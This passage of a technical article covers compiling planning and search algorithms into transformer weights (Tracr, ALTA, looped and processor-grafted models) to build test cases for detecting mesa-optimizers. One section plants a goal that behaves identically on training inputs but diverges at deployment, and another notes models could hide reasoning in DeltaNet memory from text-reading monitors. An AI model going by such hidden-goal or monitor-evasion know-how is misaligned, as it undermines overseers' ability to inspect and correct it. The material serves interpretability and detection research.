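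The lookups are smaller still in the early rounds. Before round 1 the only possible distances are 0 and 5, so each lookup has four entries. Before round 2 the possible distances are 0, 1 and 5, which makes nine entries, and before round 3 there are four possible distances, which makes sixteen. The three rounds therefore need 2 × (4 + 9 + 16) = 58 entries. Setting up the first row takes another 5 and choosing a move takes 25, for a total of 88. Some of these entries are never used, such as the one for a goal on both sides of a cell, because Tracr may list values or combinations that never occur.

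Each round takes two layers. In the first, two attention heads fetch the neighbours' distances and the MLP finds the smaller one. The second uses only its MLP, which updates the cell's own distance. Another layer at the start sets up the first row, and two at the end choose the move and copy it from the agent's cell to all positions. A planner with three rounds therefore needs nine layers. If the MLPs could take three inputs, each round would fit in one layer and the network would need only six.

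Three rounds are enough to choose the correct move wherever the goal is, but not to find every distance. With the goal at cell 0, the row after three rounds is 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, although the last number should be 4. An agent at cell 4 still moves left, because the 3 on its left is less than its own 5. After only two rounds, the row would be 0, 1, 2, 5, 5. The two 5s would tie, and the agent would move right, where there is no cell.

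Since RASP has no loops, the network contains a separate copy of the update for each round. The copies differ because the number of possible distances grows with each round.

### What each design costs

Longer plans make design A wider and design B deeper. With *T* moves, design A needs 2<sup>*T*</sup> positions but always five layers. Design B needs *T* − 1 rounds, or 2*T* + 1 layers, to choose the right move for an agent *T* cells from the goal. The table assumes three possible start cells for design A and a row of *T* + 1 cells for design B.

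| Moves | A: positions | A: layers | A: lookup entries | B: positions | B: layers | B: lookup entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 107 | 5 | 9 | 88 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5 | 6,167 | 11 | 21 | 900 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5 | 6,291,499 | 21 | 41 | 6,200 |

The ranking step adds to the computation in design A because it compares each plan's key with every other plan's key. With ten moves, that is already more than a million comparisons. The ranks do not have to be precise, however, because the program only needs to distinguish rank 0 from all the others. For example, mistaking rank 900 for rank 901 does not affect the result.

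Design B needs less computation because many plans end in the same cell. From any one start, the 1,024 ten-move plans can end in only 11 different cells. Design A works out and scores each plan separately, while design B stores one number per cell, which applies to every route through that cell. This works only if the rest of the route can be judged from the current cell alone. If the objective were to reach the goal with as few changes of direction as possible, a cell's distance would not be enough, because whether the next move counts as a change of direction depends on the previous move. Design B would then need a separate value for each combination of cell and previous direction, while design A would only need a different score, since each position represents a complete plan.

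Design A has constant depth only because a formula gives the end cell. If the input also showed walls, and a move into a wall left the agent in place, the end cell would depend on which walls the agent hit along the way. Each position would have to simulate its plan one move at a time, using attention to check the next cell for a wall. Design A's depth would then also grow with the number of moves, and it would still have 2<sup>*T*</sup> plans to simulate.

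Walls are easier to add to design B. The first line can give every wall cell the value 6, and the update can leave a 6 unchanged. Neither lookup needs another input, so a round still takes two layers. On a two-dimensional grid, a round takes three layers because each cell has four neighbours. The first layer finds the smaller of the left and right values and, in parallel, the smaller of the up and down values. The second compares the two results, and the third updates the cell.

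Neither planner is an efficient way to solve its problem unless walls or some other part of the world can vary. For a fixed goal, a lookup table with three rows, one for each start cell, could replace design A, and a table with five rows could replace design B. But on a 5 × 5 grid where any cell except the start and the goal may be blocked, each pair of start and goal has 2<sup>23</sup> possible layouts, or more than eight million. A table would need a row for each layout, while design B only needs enough rounds for the longest route.

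Both designs also assume that positions can attend to later positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes that removing this ability significantly changes how one programs in RASP. With causal attention, design A would count only the better plans that come earlier in the list. From cell 0 with the goal at cell 3, the first plan (LLL) and the last (RRR) would both have rank 0, so the final position would output a mixture of the two. In design B, no information could pass from the goal at cell 3 to cells 0, 1 and 2.

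### Which requirements for search they meet

Design A clearly represents several options, since each of the eight plans has its own position and its own end cell. The second line of the program is an identifiable part that scores them, and the choice depends on those scores. When the plans start from cell 2, overwriting the score of LRR with 0 lowers its key from 12 to 4, and the output changes to RLR. Overwriting the score of LLL with 1 instead raises its key to 15, and the network outputs LLL even though that plan ends at −1.

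The fourth requirement, a goal that someone can replace on its own, depends on how the programmer divides up the work. In the five-layer version, only the score lookup contains the goal. The three-layer version runs the same search over eight plans and gives the same answers, but a single table of 24 entries determines both where each plan ends and how good that outcome is, so the goal is not separate. Changing it would require recomputing where every plan ends.

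Design B is harder to judge because it never represents a plan. No part of the network stands for "right, right, right", even when that is the route the agent will take. At the end, it compares the distances for the two cells next to the agent. If single moves count as options, these are two options scored by distance. Someone who expects search to consider whole plans would conclude that design B does not search.

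It seems more reasonable to count it as search. Hubinger and colleagues say an optimizer can search through possible outputs, and the two moves are possible outputs. The distances also take longer routes into account. The 3 at cell 0 is the length of the shortest route from there, and the network finds it by discarding the worse continuation at each cell. But this is a different kind of search from design A's, and a detector that looks for a list of candidate plans would miss it.

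The scores in design B also have no single source. The goal appears only in the first line, but all the rounds together produce each distance. The agent's choice depends on these distances. With the goal at cell 3 and the agent at cell 2, the final distances for the cells to its left and right are 2 and 0, so it moves right. Overwriting the 0 with a 5 makes it move left.

Interventions in earlier rounds can be misleading. Suppose the agent is at cell 0, and someone overwrites the distance at cell 2 with a 5 after round 1. In round 2, cell 2 reads the 0 at the goal again and recovers its distance of 1. The final row is 5, 2, 1, 0, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, and the agent still moves right. An observer who looked only at the move could wrongly conclude that the network does not use the distance at cell 2 to work out the route.

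## Keeping the goal separate and testing that it can be swapped

A programmer can store a planner's goal in a lookup table in the weights, in a token of the input, or in a fixed vector that the scoring layers read. The goal can be replaced in all three cases, but a goal in the input does not resemble one that belongs to the network itself.

### Where the goal can sit

Design A, the planner that lists all eight plans, uses a lookup table with nine rows, one for each cell where a plan can end, from −3 to 5. When the goal is cell 3, the row for cell 3 writes a score of 1 and the other rows write 0. Nothing in the residual stream represents the goal itself, so an observer can only infer it from the scores.

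The programmer could put the goal in the input by adding a ninth position with a goal token. Attention in the first layer, which design A does not use, could copy the token to the eight plan positions, and the second layer could compare it with each plan's end cell. The same weights would then plan for any goal in the vocabulary.

When the goal is stored as a fixed vector, a small table writes the same value, such as "goal: 3", at every position, whatever the user enters. The scoring layer compares each end cell with that value, so changing the value in the table changes the goal.

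The worry about mesa-optimizers is that training may produce a network with a goal that nobody gave it. The lookup table and the fixed vector both model this, since the goal is present on every input. A planner that takes its goal from the prompt is more like a navigation app, where the user enters the destination.

Responding to a new goal token is also weaker evidence of search, since a lookup table with 27 rows, one for each combination of start cell and goal, would respond the same way. A detector that finds the goal inside such a network may only have found a copy of the input. NicholasKees and janus argue that a general-purpose search algorithm has to take its target as an input. That input can come from the user or from another part of the network.

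The fixed vector makes the goal easier to swap when a planner scores options in several layers. Without it, a planner that scores in three layers would need three copies of the goal table, because layers do not share weights, and a swap would have to change all three. If the layers all read the same vector, a swap only has to change that vector.

### How compilation can mix the goal with the rest

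Even if a program defines the goal on its own line, the compiled network may not have a separate part for it, because Tracr can merge the elementwise operations that compute a prediction and a score into a single table.

Tracr's code merges fewer operations than the description by Lindner and colleagues suggests. An elementwise operation with one input is a `Map`, and one with two inputs is usually a `SequenceMap`. If a program applies a `Map` directly to another `Map`, Tracr composes the two functions and keeps only the combined one. It does not merge a `SequenceMap` with its neighbours. The compile function has no setting to turn merging off, but setting `simplify=False` on `Map` keeps the two operations separate.

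Design A keeps the end cell separate from the goal if the programmer writes the end cell as a single function of the start cell and the position, because that makes it a `SequenceMap`. If the programmer instead writes it as ordinary arithmetic, `tokens + 2*rights(indices) - 3`, the final subtraction is a `Map`. The score that follows is also a `Map`, so Tracr merges the two. The network then stores a number 3 higher than the end cell, and the goal table does the subtraction as well as the scoring.

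Merging causes a bigger problem if the agent always starts at cell 2. The end cell then depends only on the plan, so the whole prediction is a `Map`, and Tracr merges it with the score. The resulting table maps the eight plan numbers directly to the scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. To change the goal, someone would have to recompute where every plan ends.

Setting `simplify=False` prevents this, and so does an attention step between the two operations. In that step, each position copies its own end cell, and the scoring table works on the copy. The copy takes up extra dimensions but usually no extra layer, since the attention in the scoring layer would otherwise be unused. Design B, which spreads distances from the goal, already has attention between the row that sets the goal and the updates that follow.

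The other threat is that a new goal can change the values Tracr infers for a categorical variable, and therefore how many dimensions the variable has. Suppose the programmer scores each plan as 6 minus its final distance from the goal. With the goal at cell 3, the scores run from 0 to 6. With the goal at cell 1, no plan ends more than 4 cells away, so the scores run from 2 to 6. The score then has five dimensions instead of seven, and the number of possible keys falls from 56 to 40. The key lookup and the ranking step both change size, although the programmer changed only the goal. A test that compared only goals 3 and −1 would miss this, because both give seven possible scores.

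A fixed vector has a similar problem. If its table gives 3 for every input, Tracr lists 3 as the only possible goal and builds a scoring lookup for that goal alone. The network has no dimension for "goal: −1", so nobody can write that goal into it later.

The programmer can fix this by making the range of values the same for every goal. Design A's original score already does this, since it takes the values 0 and 1 for any goal among the nine end cells. For other scores, the programmer can add tokens that no user will ever enter, because Tracr considers every token in the vocabulary. An unused start token can lead to made-up end cells, and the scoring table can give those cells every score in the range. Similarly, nine unused tokens that stand for the nine goals would give the fixed vector nine dimensions. The scoring lookup would then have 81 entries and could handle any of the goals.

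### Testing a swap from cell 3 to cell −1

Five tests can establish whether a compiled planner's goal can be swapped. Their order matters because a failure in an early test makes the later results hard to interpret. The table gives the correct results for design A, worked out by hand, and its output when every plan scores 0.

| Start cell | Goal 3 | Goal −1 | Every plan scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
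| 0 | RRR | LLR | LLL |
| 1 | LLL | LLL | LLL |
| 2 | LRR | LLL | LLL |

From cell 1, no plan can reach either goal, so the planner falls back on the first plan in its list.

One test checks that the network agrees with a reference planner, which should be an ordinary program that moves the agent one cell at a time. If the planner used the same formula as the RASP program, both could make the same mistakes. Design A has only three proper inputs, one for each start cell, but the network also accepts inputs whose eight positions don't all hold the same start cell. There are 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 possible inputs, few enough to compare the network with the RASP program on every one.

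The programmer compiles the planner again with the goal at −1 and compares the two sets of weights. Matching dimensions by name is safer than matching them by number, since their order may differ between compilations. Only the scoring table in the second layer's MLP should differ. The row for cell 3 now writes a score of 0, and the row for cell −1 writes a score of 1. Each row has one number for each of the two scores, so four numbers change.

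This comparison cannot show that the changed part only does scoring. In the three-layer version of design A, the change would also be confined to one table, but the programmer would need to know where the plans end to fill in the 8 changed entries. So the programmer should also check that the new table can be written without predicting anything.

**Correct plans after the swap.** The programmer copies only the scoring table from the second network into the first and runs the planner from every start cell. The answers should match the column for goal −1. The result from cell 0 is the informative one, because the correct plan from cell 2 is LLL, which the planner also outputs when it finds no successful plan. A second version of design A that breaks ties in favour of the latest plan would help, because it would choose LLL only if LLL scored higher than every other plan.

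**Removing the scoring block.** If the scores determine the choice, removing the scoring block should stop the planner from choosing plans by where they end. But setting the block's output to zero breaks more than the goal. It produces an empty score rather than a score of 0, and the key lookup turns that into an empty key. Every plan then gets rank 0, and the output is an equal mixture of all eight plans. Damage to many other parts of the network could have a similar effect.

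A better test replaces the block with a table that gives every end cell a score of 0. The rest of the network still works, and the answer becomes LLL for every start cell. With the goal at 3, the swap changes the answers for start cells 0 and 2. With the goal at −1, it changes only the answer for start cell 0.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a network into another. Here the experimenter runs the two planners, which have different goals, from cell 0 and copies values between them. Their end cells are identical, so copying those should have no effect. Copying all eight scores from the planner with goal −1 should change the other planner's answer from RRR to LLR. Copying them in the opposite direction should change LLR to RRR.

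Copying a single score can be misleading. If the experimenter copies the score of LLR into the planner with goal 3, LLR gets a key of 14, beats RRR's 8 and becomes the answer. But copying the score of RRR into the planner with goal −1 doesn't change the answer, because RRR and LLR then both have a score of 1 and the tie-break favours LLR. An experimenter who tried only this second patch could wrongly conclude that the scores don't affect the planner's answer.

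### Planting a goal that only sometimes agrees

The same scoring table lets a programmer build a small mesa-optimizer whose objective is known. Suppose the intended goal is to reach a door at cell 3, and cells 3 and −3 are both red. To plant the goal of reaching a red cell instead, the programmer sets the score in the row for cell −3 to 1 and changes nothing else.

From cell 2, plans can end at −1, 1, 3 or 5. The only red cell among these is 3, which has the door, so the planner chooses LRR under either goal. From cell 1, it can reach neither red cell and outputs LLL under either goal. From cell 0, LLL ends at −3 and RRR ends at 3. Both score 1 under the planted goal, and the tie-break chooses LLL, so the agent walks away from the door.

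If cells 1 and 2 stand for training and cell 0 for deployment, neither the network's behaviour nor its activations on the training inputs can reveal the planted goal, because both are identical under the two goals. The networks differ only in a row that no plan from cell 1 or 2 uses. An investigator could find this difference by examining the weights, trying cell 0, or overwriting an end cell with −3 and seeing the score change to 1.

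A fixed vector would make the planted goal much easier to find. The network would contain "goal: red" instead of "goal: door" on every input, even when both goals lead to the same plan. A detector that succeeds on the vector version could therefore fail completely on the table version, so researchers should build both.

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposed using this kind of swap to make trained AI systems safe. Researchers would find the system's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions. They would then find its search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. He called the strategy "Just Retarget the Search".

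If retargeting worked, the system would no longer pursue a goal that training had produced by accident. Researchers would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Wentworth also thought researchers might have to repeat the retargeting during training, while the search was only partly formed.

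The proposal assumes that the system has internal concepts matching the ones people care about, and that it runs a search that can take a new target. A compiled planner meets both conditions because its programmer built it that way. "Goal: −1" is an exact value with its own dimension. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a trained system's concepts for what people care about could exist and still be very fuzzy. Rewiring a search to aim at a fuzzy concept might not produce the intended goal.

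Commenters on Wentworth's post criticized the assumption about search the most. One expected that the systems people care about would probably not run a retargetable search, because search is less efficient than heuristics. A network might well choose the best of ten plans, or a million, but most of the work would lie in deciding which plans to consider, and a new target might not change that decision.

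In Design A, a plan needs at least two moves to the right to reach cell 3 from any of the three start cells. A planner specialized for that goal could therefore keep only LRR, RLR, RRL and RRR. It would still reach cell 3 whenever that is possible, and its scoring table would still be separate, so a weight comparison would show a clean swap to goal −1. But none of the four plans can reach −1, so all would score 0 and the tie-break would choose LRR. From cell 2, the agent would still walk to cell 3, its old goal. With the original goal, the planner would answer LRR instead of LLL from cell 1, where no plan can reach cell 3. If the first test accepted any answer from cell 1, the planner would pass the first two tests and fail the third.

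Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics specialized for winning. If someone retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible, those heuristics would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would have to be recomputed. The commenter thought finding equally good heuristics for the new target would probably take a separate learning process.

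One reply in the discussion was that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives a straight-line estimate of the distance to any destination. A general-purpose search could generate such heuristics itself for each new problem. NicholasKees and janus add that even a network trained for a single target might benefit from a retargetable search if it breaks problems into parts, since each part has its own target. Researchers would then have to retarget only the outermost search, without changing the searches it uses for subproblems.

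These arguments do not settle what training produces. A retargetable search seems more likely in a system that must handle many goals than in one that always pursues the same goal, where specialized shortcuts carry no penalty. One commenter pointed out that detecting a search and its target would be valuable even if nobody could change the target, because developers could restart training and try to steer it towards a better one.

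Huang and colleagues recovered short programs from small trained transformers, which is some direct evidence that trained networks can have separable parts. They first rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent program in a dialect of RASP, under an assumption about its layer normalization. The program's size grows exponentially with the network's depth, so they use interventions to remove components that have no causal effect and replace the remaining matrices with simple operations where they can. If researchers applied the method to a transformer trained to plan, they could check whether the goal had its own line in the recovered program, and then try to swap it.

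## Running searches longer than the network is deep

Design B, the planner that spreads distances out from the goal, needs two more layers for every extra move, so its nine-layer version plans at most four moves ahead. A transformer can search for longer by reusing the same weights, either by repeating its layers before answering or by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back.

### What one pass can compute

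Each round of updates in design B carries information one cell further, so three rounds cannot carry it four cells. But another algorithm may need fewer steps for the same problem. On an open row, for example, the distance to the goal is the difference between two cell numbers, which a single lookup can compute.

Complexity theory gives a limit that holds for every algorithm. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) cites a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that one pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if constant-depth circuits can solve it, with size that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length and gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. The result assumes that the numbers inside the network have at most on the order of log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens, that a very simple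 procedure can compute the position encodings, and that the network writes no intermediate tokens.

TC⁰ includes sorting, multiplication and, as Sah notes, division of long integers. Complexity theorists generally believe that it leaves out some problems that ordinary programs solve quickly, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in an arbitrary road network. If they are right, no transformer that fits the assumptions can decide this in one pass for road networks of every size. The limit on search therefore depends on an unproven conjecture, unlike the limit on design B.

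It also concerns only what happens as problems grow. A big enough compiled network can handle every maze up to a fixed size.

In design A, every extra move doubles the number of positions. A programmer can reduce depth with a smaller increase in width by having the network store the distance between every pair of cells. Each round could then join two known routes into one twice as long, so ten rounds would cover 1,024 moves. The depth would still grow with the maze, but much more slowly.

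### Repeating one block with ALTA

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language that can express loops and a compiler for it. An ALTA program compiles to a transformer whose layers all share weights, so the network runs for longer by passing the residual stream through the same layer again. The program can also include a stopping condition, which makes the number of passes depend on the input.

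A program has three parts: variables, attention heads that fetch values from other positions, and a function for the MLP. Shaw and colleagues illustrate them with a program that checks whether a list contains an odd number of 1s. Each position holds a running result and a marker that shows whether the result is final. At first only the leftmost position is final. In every pass, each position that is not yet final but whose left neighbour is combines the neighbour's result with its own and becomes final. For the input 1, 0, 1, the results change to 1, 1, 1 in the first pass and 1, 1, 0 in the second. The 0 in the last position means the number of 1s is even.

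Design B fits the same pattern, because its rounds all do the same thing:

```
dist = 0 in cell 3, 5 in the other cells      # set once, by position

repeat:
    left  = dist at the cell to the left      # attention head
    right = dist at the cell to the right     # attention head
    dist  = min(dist, min(left, right) + 1)   # MLP
    move  = "L" if left < right else "R"      # MLP
```

The end cells again read from themselves, and the distances update exactly as in the Tracr version, with one pass per round. In a fourth pass, every cell computes its move from the finished row, and the user reads the move at the agent's cell. A row of 21 cells needs 20 passes through one layer, whereas Tracr needs 41 different layers.

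The goal appears only in the starting distances, which ALTA stores in the table that gives each position its initial values. Moving the goal from cell 3 to cell 1 requires changing only the entries for those two cells. This cannot change the size of any variable, because in ALTA the programmer declares each variable's possible values. Tracr infers the possible values, so a new goal could alter other parts of a planner.

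ALTA also builds its MLPs from transition rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that variable to this value", whereas Tracr writes a table with an entry for every combination of inputs. If no rule applies, the variable stays as it is. Shaw and colleagues report that these rules can make the MLP many orders of magnitude smaller.

The planner's distance update has three inputs with six possible values each, or 216 combinations. Only 90 of them lower the distance, so 90 rules are enough. This saving is modest. On a row of 21 cells, the same approach takes 6,370 rules, about as many as the 6,200 lookup entries in Tracr's unrolled version.

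The programmer can use far fewer rules when there is one goal and each move adds 1 to the distance, because the first distance to reach a cell is then always correct. The planner needs a rule only for cases where a cell has no distance yet and exactly one of its neighbours has one. This takes 8 rules for five cells and 40 for 21 cells, plus some that clear the fetched values after each pass. If moves added different amounts, the first distance to arrive might not be the smallest, and the planner would have to compare distances again.

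A stopping condition would let the planner finish as soon as every cell had a distance. Walls might make some cells unreachable, and those cells would never get a distance, so the programmer would also have to set a maximum number of passes.

Most language models do not repeat a layer in this way. But a looped planner with a fixed number of passes is equivalent to an ordinary transformer with identical weights in each layer, so researchers can still use it to test detectors built for ordinary transformers. The test would probably be easy, because the same head does the same job in every layer.

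Shaw and colleagues also used ALTA to study why training may not find an algorithm that a transformer can represent. They proved that if a training set does not require some part of a program, some of the compiled network's parameters can change freely without affecting any prediction on that set. The planted goal of reaching a red cell is a small example, because data from start cells 1 and 2 does not determine the score of cell −3. Training on a program's intermediate values, which ALTA can supply, sometimes led a network to learn the intended algorithm, but it could not determine a value that no training example used.

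### A general machine in a loop

A looped network can also run a procedure given in its input instead of its weights. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer whose input contains both instructions and memory. Each pass through the loop carries out an instruction and updates the memory. A constant number of layers is enough for program counters, function calls and conditional branches.

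*Loom*, a later design with a larger instruction set, describes their network as executing a single type of instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". The instruction subtracts one memory value from another, stores the result, and jumps to a given line of the program if the result is zero or negative. Given enough memory, programs using only this instruction can compute anything a computer can.

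To run a planner on this machine, the user would put both the planning program and the goal in the input rather than in the weights.

Training can also produce such a general machine, at least when that is the goal. Papailiopoulos, in *Can You Train a Computer?*, describes a transformer trained by gradient descent to execute SUBLEQ. When looped, it ran programs for Fibonacci numbers, division and square roots that it had never seen in training, with more than 99.5% accuracy.

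### Writing the steps out

The other way to compute for longer is to generate tokens, as chatbots already do. Every time a transformer writes a token, it runs another pass with that token as part of its input. A search can take as many passes as it needs if the tokens record what the next step requires.

The difficulty is that a transformer can't overwrite old values in memory as a computer does, and can only add to the end of its text. The construction in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) handles this by writing each new value as a block of tokens that includes its memory address. To read an address, the network finds the latest block with that address. The weights contain the definitions of the instruction types.

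Percepta, an AI company, built a working system of this kind. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that interprets WebAssembly, a simple instruction set into which programmers can compile C and other languages. The network is small, with seven layers, a residual stream of 36 dimensions and 18 attention heads per layer, which leaves two dimensions for each head. Each instruction takes at most five tokens. To add 3 and 5, the program puts 3 and then 5 on a stack, adds them and outputs the result. The network writes out the value after every step.

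Two dimensions are enough to look up a memory address. When the network stores a value at address *j*, it gives that position the key (2*j*, −*j*²). To read address *i*, a head uses the query (*i*, 1), and its score for each key is

$$(i,1)\cdot(2j,-j^2) = 2ij - j^2 = i^2 - (i-j)^2.$$

The score is highest when *j* = *i*, and at least 1 lower for every other whole-number *j*. For address 2, the keys for addresses 1, 2 and 3 score 3, 4 and 3. A repost of Percepta's article gives the key as (2*j*, *j*²), without the minus sign. That cannot be right, because the scores would then be 5, 12 and 21, and the head would read address 3.

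Percepta uses hard-max attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score. If every address held one value, ordinary softmax attention would give the correct address only about 56% of the weight, because neighbouring addresses have similar scores. Multiplying the scores by a large number, as Tracr does, would also concentrate the weight on the correct address.

The formula does not yet handle overwriting. If the network stores 7 at address 2 and later stores 9 there, the two keys are identical. Percepta's heads average tied values, so the head would read 8. One solution is to add a small bonus to the second coordinate of later keys. As long as the bonus stays below 1, the head reads the latest value at the requested address without picking up a value from a neighbouring one.

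The two-dimensional keys also make long runs practical. Normally, a transformer that has written a million tokens compares each new query with a million keys. In two dimensions, the highest-scoring key is the point furthest in the direction of the query, which is always on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the set of keys. Percepta stores this boundary in a data structure that can find the point in logarithmic time, or roughly 20 steps for a million keys.

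With this method the network writes more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. Tzamos reports that it ran a Sudoku solver with 100% accuracy on hard puzzles and solved a famously difficult one by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. At 30,000 tokens per second, three minutes allows 5.4 million tokens. Depth therefore doesn't prevent a seven-layer network from running a search with a very large number of sequential steps.

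### What Percepta compiled

Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", but also mentions "compilation machinery" that generated the weights. The weights were almost certainly compiled rather than learned. Percepta describes its public code as a way to "compile programs directly into transformer weights", and *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a write-up on austegard.com of an independent attempt to check the work, also treats the claim as being about compiling an interpreter.

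Percepta compiled the Sudoku solver too, but only in the ordinary sense, from C to WebAssembly, and the network received the result as tokens. The network's weights contain a general machine that could also run a tax calculator. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026), which summarizes the project as executing arbitrary C programs, treats this generality as the main achievement, but it is a drawback for research on mesa-optimizers because the network has no goal of its own.

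A planner on this machine could have its goal written into the program in the prompt. If the goal were cell 3, the program could include the instruction to put 3 on the stack, which Percepta writes as `i32.const 03 00 00 00`. Changing the goal to cell 4 would mean changing 03 to 04, without changing any weights. Anyone could find the goal by reading the program, and could follow the search in the output, which would include the values it computed.

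In the March article, Tzamos proposes compiling whole programs into the weights as a next step, so that they no longer need to be supplied as tokens. Percepta's code and a later post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*, appear to take that step. PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*, an AI-written summary, describes the post as being about representing traditional programs as weights. If Percepta compiled a planner this way, any goal written into the program would also move into the weights. A compiled 3-SAT solver that backtracks also has its search procedure in the weights and outputs its steps as tokens.

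### Processors inside pretrained language models

Late in 2026, several developers began adding compiled components to existing language models. *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) added a RISC-V processor to Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The processor occupies 11 extra layers before the original ones and can run C and MicroPython programs. According to OpenNET's *Qwenputer* (2026), it passes the official RISC-V tests. *nesformer* (dbreunig) did the same with the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor.

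Qwenputer has memory that it can overwrite, unlike Percepta's network. Many of Qwen's layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a table *S* and updates it at every token instead of looking back over all earlier tokens. In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{\text{new}} = gS + \beta\,k\,(v - gS^{\top}k)^{\top},$$

where *k* is a key, *v* the value to store, *g* the share of the old table that the layer keeps, and β the strength of the write. Suppose *g* and β are both 1 and the key has a 1 in row 5 and 0 elsewhere. The update then subtracts the old contents of row 5, adds *v* and leaves the other rows alone. The table works like computer memory, with one row per address.

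PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026) reports that Qwenputer got between 97.5% and 100% right on sets of 40 arithmetic questions. The original model scored between 95% and 100% with Python as an external tool, so Qwenputer's main advantage is that it needs no separate interpreter. The processor roughly doubles the size of the model. divagr1925's *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer* lists 9 billion parameters, and the file takes up 18.8 gigabytes.

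Qwenputer still needs an outside program to load the processor's basic software into the DeltaNet tables. A planner written in C would run from the same memory and store its goal there, so researchers who examined only the weights and the visible text would miss the goal. Agrawal argues in a follow-up post that models with DeltaNet layers could similarly learn to hide their reasoning in this memory from monitors that read only the text.

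Running everything as processor instructions is slow. Agrawal later extended the design into QwenPU, which can run a tiny story-writing model as a C program. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) calculate that QwenPU needs about 25,000 tokens for each character of a story. They compiled a different story generator directly into 40 layers in front of Qwen3.5-0.8B, and it needs one token per character. In their tests, its output exactly matched that of a separate copy of the generator.

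Direct compilation required restricting the generator to small whole numbers, because Qwen's number format represents every integer exactly only up to 256. This restriction probably contributed to the generator's weaker predictions. It needed 1.145 bits per character to encode unseen stories, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs. The combined file is 18.1 gigabytes, which is very large for a model with 0.8 billion parameters.

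The same choice applies to planners. Compiling a planner directly would make it much faster and could put its goal in the weights, while a compiled processor could run any planner that fits in its memory. *LM²* also shows that compilation does not always provide ground truth. The generator's 5.7 million integer weights came from training, and the compiler only reproduced them. Researchers know exactly what arithmetic the layers perform, but not what procedure that arithmetic carries out. A planner that was trained and then compiled would be just as hard to interpret.

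Sah's exact arithmetic circuits, from November 2026, add, subtract and multiply numbers of up to six digits inside IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, with a limit on the size of products. They don't use a processor, and Sah calculated the new weights without any training examples.

The main obstacle was normalization, which Tracr leaves out. Both language models rescale the residual stream by an amount that varies from token to token, so a stored 7 may become 3.5. Sah stores a reference value of 1 next to the 7. If normalization halves both, they become 3.5 and 0.5, but their ratio is still 7. The MLPs have no operation for division, so the circuit approximates the ratio by adding up the outputs of many gates with different scales. A planner could use the same technique to preserve its scores inside an ordinary language model.

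The table gives results for 1,200 arithmetic problems, the memory the models used, and the time they took to read 2,048 tokens. The "Compact" version skips the many zeros in the added weights.

| | Granite, original | Granite, compact | Qwen, original | Qwen, compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number in answer correct | 15.7% | 97.1% | 47.3% | 99.5% |
| Memory (GiB) | 6.83 | 7.89 | 7.94 | 10.65 |
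| Reading time (ms) | 95.6 | 130.1 | 290.8 | 433.7 |

The accuracies after grafting come from the full version, which stores the zeros and takes 13.55 GiB for Granite and 19.09 GiB for Qwen. Other abilities hardly changed. On a set of school mathematics problems, Granite went from 73.2% to 74.2% and Qwen from 75.6% to 76.4%. The circuits also stayed inactive on all 11,134 texts that should not have triggered them.

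These circuits have no goal, since they compute one answer without evaluating alternatives. They also run in a single pass, so the network's depth would again limit a planner built from them unless the language model wrote out intermediate steps.

*Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) comes closer to search. AI agents wrote small modules directly into the weights of frozen language models. One module lets the model attempt a problem several times and vote on the answer within a single call. With such modules, Qwen3-0.6B-Base improved from 41% to 55% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The voting module chooses among candidate answers by how often the attempts agree, without measuring how well any of them meets a goal.

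## A compiled 3-SAT solver that backtracks

In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) put a complete search algorithm into transformer weights and tested it on about 100,000 problems. Their network solves 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, by guessing, deducing and reversing guesses that fail. It writes each step as a token. This is the fullest worked example of compiled search, although its goal is hard to change.

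### Guess, deduce, backtrack

3-SAT asks whether any choice of true and false values for some variables makes a formula true. The formula consists of clauses, which must all hold. Each clause joins up to three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses:

$$(\lnot x_1 \lor x_2)\land(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)\land(x_1 \lor x_2)\land(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3)$$

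DPLL, a classic algorithm from the early 1960s, could solve it like this:

1. Guess that *x*<sub>1</sub> is true.
2. Deduce what follows. Clause 1 now requires *x*<sub>2</sub> to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false. The solver picks one, say true.
3. Clause 2 has no literal left that could be true, which is a conflict.
4. Backtrack to the guess and reverse it, so *x*<sub>1</sub> is false.
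5. Clause 3 now requires *x*<sub>2</sub> to be true, and clause 4 then requires *x*<sub>3</sub> to be true. All four clauses hold.

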